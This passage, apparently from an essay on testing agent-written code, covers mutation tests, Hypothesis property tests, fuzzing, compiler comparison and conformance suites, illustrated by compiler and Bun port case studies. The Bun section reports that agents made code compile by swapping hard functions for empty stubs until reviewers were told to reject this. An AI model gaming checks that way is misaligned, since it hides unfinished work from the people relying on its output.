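*MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that updates tests, labels each surviving fault for its language model. The model should extend coverage if no test runs the line, and strengthen the assertions if a test runs it without failing. The advice to strengthen assertions is incomplete. In the delivery example, the tests at 20 and 80 already had the right assertions, but no test used an order of 50.

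Agents can write tests that catch nearly all the surviving faults. For *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in large software systems, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote extra tests for the faults the original tests missed. This raised the share caught from 61% to 96% of 1,688 faults. That overstates the improvement for real bugs, because the score is based on the same faults the agents wrote the tests to catch. The benchmark avoids ACH's main weakness, since each new test has to check a result stated in the task's written proposal rather than whatever the code happens to do.

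### General rules and generated inputs

A property is a rule that should hold for every valid input. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks the rule on each one, so nobody has to work out the expected result for each case. Suppose the shop sends product names to its warehouse as one line of text:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def encode(names):
    return ",".join(names)

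def decode(text):
    return text.split(",")

@given(st.lists(st.text()))
def test_round_trip(names):
    assert decode(encode(names)) == names
```

The property is that encoding a list and then decoding it returns the same list, or decode(encode(x)) = x. Hypothesis, a Python library, generates 100 lists of text by default and runs the test on each. When one fails, it searches for the simplest list that still fails and reports it. Here it finds the empty list, which comes back as a list containing one empty name. If the programmer fixes that case, Hypothesis can find `[","]`, a list whose only product name is a comma, which comes back as two empty names. A handwritten test with "tea" and "coffee" would miss both bugs, and the second bug would split "Tea, green" into two products.

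A property usually constrains the output less than an exact expected value does. If both functions used semicolons but the warehouse's software expected commas, the round trip would still work. Some properties hold for both the right code and the wrong code. For example, delivery never costs more for a larger order, whether the function uses `>=` or `>`.

The generated inputs matter as much as the rule. Randomly drawn order totals would seldom be exactly 50, so a good generator includes boundary values.

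*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Code, that writes the properties itself. Given a Python file, module or function, the agent works out what should be true of the code, turns those properties into Hypothesis tests and runs them. If it decides a failure is a false alarm, it refines the test. Otherwise it writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem. In a transcript accompanying the project, Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, the agent reads the documentation and tests of `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. A test of this function can, for example, require every draw to be above zero without predicting any of them. The agent finds an input that breaks one of the properties it inferred.

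Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran their agent on 100 Python packages in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*. They judged 56% of the bug reports they reviewed to be valid, and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. Of the 21 valid-looking reports that ranked highest, 86% were valid. The bugs it found include some in widely used packages such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several.

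Close to half of the agent's reports were wrong, and the ranking helped a lot. The invalid reports come from the usual oracle problem, since an agent can infer a rule that the developers never intended. These packages are also mature and well documented, whereas an agent that infers properties from its own new code has much less to go on and may just restate what the code does.

Fuzzing tries more generated inputs and needs a simpler oracle. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes an input at random, keeps the new version if it runs code that no earlier input reached, and repeats this millions of times. It usually checks only for crashes, hangs and misuse of memory. Memory checkers help by stopping the program as soon as it misuses memory, even if the error hasn't affected the output.

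The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, fuzz all its parsers around the clock. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and led to around 15 pull requests, which an agent wrote and people reviewed. This kind of fuzzing would not catch a parser that misread a colour, because nothing crashes.

A fuzzer can stop finding bugs while some remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) describe how Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers, stopped finding bugs in two major compilers. Other methods then found many more. Biases in how Csmith generates programs had kept it from testing parts of the compilers' code.

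### Comparison with an existing program

If another program already does the same job, it can supply the expected result for any input. A comparison test runs both programs on the same input and reports any difference.

In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes using this method to move part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. He compared two intermediate results, the parsed structure of each JavaScript program and the low-level instructions generated from it, which exposed mistakes even when they didn't change the program's final answer. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side, which tested them on inputs that no test author had chosen.

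The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. Neither the 52,898 tests in test262, a public suite for the JavaScript language, nor the project's 12,461 own tests showed a regression. But requiring an exact match means the new code has to copy any bugs in the old code, and Kling acknowledges that the Rust imitates details of the C++ design that the project may later want to simplify.

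An existing program can also help locate a bug. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler, which turns C source code into a program the machine can run. The agents got stuck on compiling Linux because it was one enormous test, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further builds narrowed it down. Halving the candidate files with each build finds one bad file among 1,000 in ten builds. This let different agents work on different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled both files in a particular pair,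 so finding them required an extra search for pairs.

Compiler developers compare compilers on randomly generated programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results print different values, at least one compiler is wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 bugs found over three years with the program generator Csmith. Every compiler tested sometimes silently produced wrong code, so even an established compiler used as a reference isn't always right.

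The method still finds bugs. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 miscompilation bugs in the compiler for a language used to write blockchain contracts, 17 of them found before they reached production. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) follows another agent-written C compiler through three revisions, testing it each time on the same 100 Csmith programs with Clang as the reference compiler. The agents' fixes removed all six cases of wrong output. Because the programs stayed the same, this confirms those fixes but can't show how the compiler handles new programs.

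Comparing outputs is an unreliable way to find bugs when correct programs can produce different results. The C standard leaves the result of some faulty programs undefined, so any output is allowed and a difference doesn't show that a compiler is wrong. In other software, timestamps, random numbers and the order of unordered lists can also vary, and the tester has to remove these differences before comparing outputs.

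### Conformance suites

A conformance suite is a large set of tests for a published standard or interface. It is meant to work with any implementation, so an agent building a new one can use it from the start.

Carlini's agents had several such suites for C. In two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. It passed 99% of the tests in most suites, including the one GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler, and could build a working Linux for three types of processor.

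To save time, each agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample so that it could recognise its own regressions, but the samples differed between agents. With 10% samples, 16 agents together cover about 81% of the tests in one round (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and with 1% samples about 15%. Near the end of the project, new features started to break old ones so often that Carlini added a CI service to block such changes. Regressions remained frequent, which he took as a sign that the model was near its limit.

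The suites missed serious bugs. Regehr (2026), whose research group made Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, followed up a report that the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. One bug made the compiler treat every unsigned 32-bit number as if it fit into a signed one. Only numbers up to 2,147,483,647 fit, so division of larger numbers could go wrong, and the compiled program would print the wrong answer with no sign of an error.

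Regehr shrank each failing program to a few lines and had Codex fix the compiler and add a test. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 programs from each tool overnight and found no more wrong output. The rule of three from earlier does apply to random programs like these, and it puts the remaining failure rate below about 1 in 67,000 for each tool's programs. Both tools use only part of the C language, so the figure doesn't cover the rest. Regehr discarded one bad repair, which Codex had based on an input that became undefined during shrinking.

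In a later post, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) counts 34 such bugs rather than 11, so the exact number is unclear. He argues that the compiler wouldn't have had them if the agents had used the two generators from the start. That is plausible, because an agent fixed the bugs quickly once somebody showed it small examples. The suites also didn't measure speed, and the compiler's output runs slower than GCC's unoptimised output. Regehr suggests that counting executed instructions would have helped, but calls this speculation.

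### The Bun port

In May 2026 Sumner had Claude agents translate Bun from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its test suite made the attempt realistic. The tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one Linux system the suite contains 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. It served as a conformance suite, though it isn't strictly one because it belongs to a single project.

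Up to 64 agents worked at once. One group translated the files, and others fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Compilation was a weak check because agents could get code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and they did this until Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. Empty functions were less able to satisfy the tests. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and after 11 days in all, the full suite passed on six platforms. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were running. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

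Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has an interest in the project's success. Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which confirms that the port is in wide use. At least two other agents reviewed each change and caught some memory errors, so the result is not due to the test suite alone.

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Four of them show what the tests had missed:

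| Regression | What a test would have needed |
|---|---|
| The release version left out a call that updates web pages during development, because the agent had put it inside a check that only debug builds run | A release build and a particular kind of React project |
| Bun crashed on text in the UTF-16 format with an odd number of bytes | A damaged or cut-off file |
| A placeholder value of 64, where the old code used 2,048, cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 | A huge project |
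| `bun update -i` printed a stray "r" after package names | A check of the exact text on an interactive screen |

The first three needed an unusual input or setting, so repeating the existing tests wouldn't have helped. Comparing the new version with the old one on generated inputs could probably have exposed the second, and perhaps the fourth.

The suite had also missed bugs in the old version. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. A port that only had to pass the suite could have kept all of them. Many of the memory bugs went away because Rust frees memory automatically and its compiler rejects some memory errors, a check that no test suite provides.

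### How the methods compare

For a test to catch a bug, it must run the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's state, the corrupted state must affect an output, and the test must check that output. The methods help with different steps.

| Method | Conditions it improves | Cost of running it | Where the oracle comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | All four, for faults like the planted ones | A test run for every fault | Usually the current or previous code |
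| Properties | Mostly corruption, through varied inputs | Often seconds for a hundred inputs | A rule that a person or agent states |
| Fuzzing | Running the code and corrupting its state | Machines that run day and night | Crashes, hangs and memory errors |
| Comparison | Checking the output, and reaching it if the test compares intermediate results | Two programs run on every input | An existing program |
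| Conformance suite | All four, within the cases its authors thought of | One long run per round of changes | A standard and the people who wrote the tests |

The table leaves out the prices of the two large projects because most of that money went to writing code. Running a big suite also takes computing resources. Bun's CI service splits the tests into 60 parts on Linux, and some tests filled the disk and crashed Sumner's machine. But the most effort usually goes into work that other people have already done, such as the years spent on Bun's tests and on the C compilers that Carlini and Regehr used for comparison.

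The methods work better together. For example, Csmith generates unusual programs but not their expected results, which a second compiler can supply. A team with a limited budget could start with property tests for code that transforms data, since these cost little, and plant faults only in the lines an agent has changed.

### Why new features gain least

Comparison and conformance suites work only if someone has already defined the correct behaviour. Carlini's agents wrote their compiler from scratch, but C was decades old, so they could check their work against a language standard and other compilers. The shop's discount codes are a much smaller task, but no other program shows whether delivery should be free on an order of 60 with a discount of 20, and no public suite covers one shop's prices.

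We can still use the old version to check behaviour that should stay the same. Without a discount, the new delivery function should return the same fee as the old one for every total, and comparing them on generated totals would test that thoroughly. For orders with a discount, the old code provides no fee to compare against. Meta's catching tests have the same limit, because they must pass on the code from before the change.

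A property can cover the new part if its author knows the rule. The shop applies the threshold to what the customer pays, so a discount of 20 on an order of 60 should give the same fee as an ordinary order of 40:

```python
assert delivery_fee(total, discount) == delivery_fee(total - discount)
```

The faulty function from the earlier example breaks this rule when the total is 60 and the discount is 20, because the left side of the equation gives 0 and the right side gives 5. But an agent that had misread the task would probably write `delivery_fee(total, discount) == delivery_fee(total)`, which the faulty function satisfies for every input Hypothesis could generate.

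Planted faults can show whether the tests for a new feature catch mistakes, provided that the expected results come from the written description. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents write a test suite from a specification, and the benchmark runs it on faulty programs, each of which breaks a rule that another programmer could plausibly get wrong. Agents struggle to write strong suites for this task. The task also assumes a written specification, but many feature requests are only a few sentences long.
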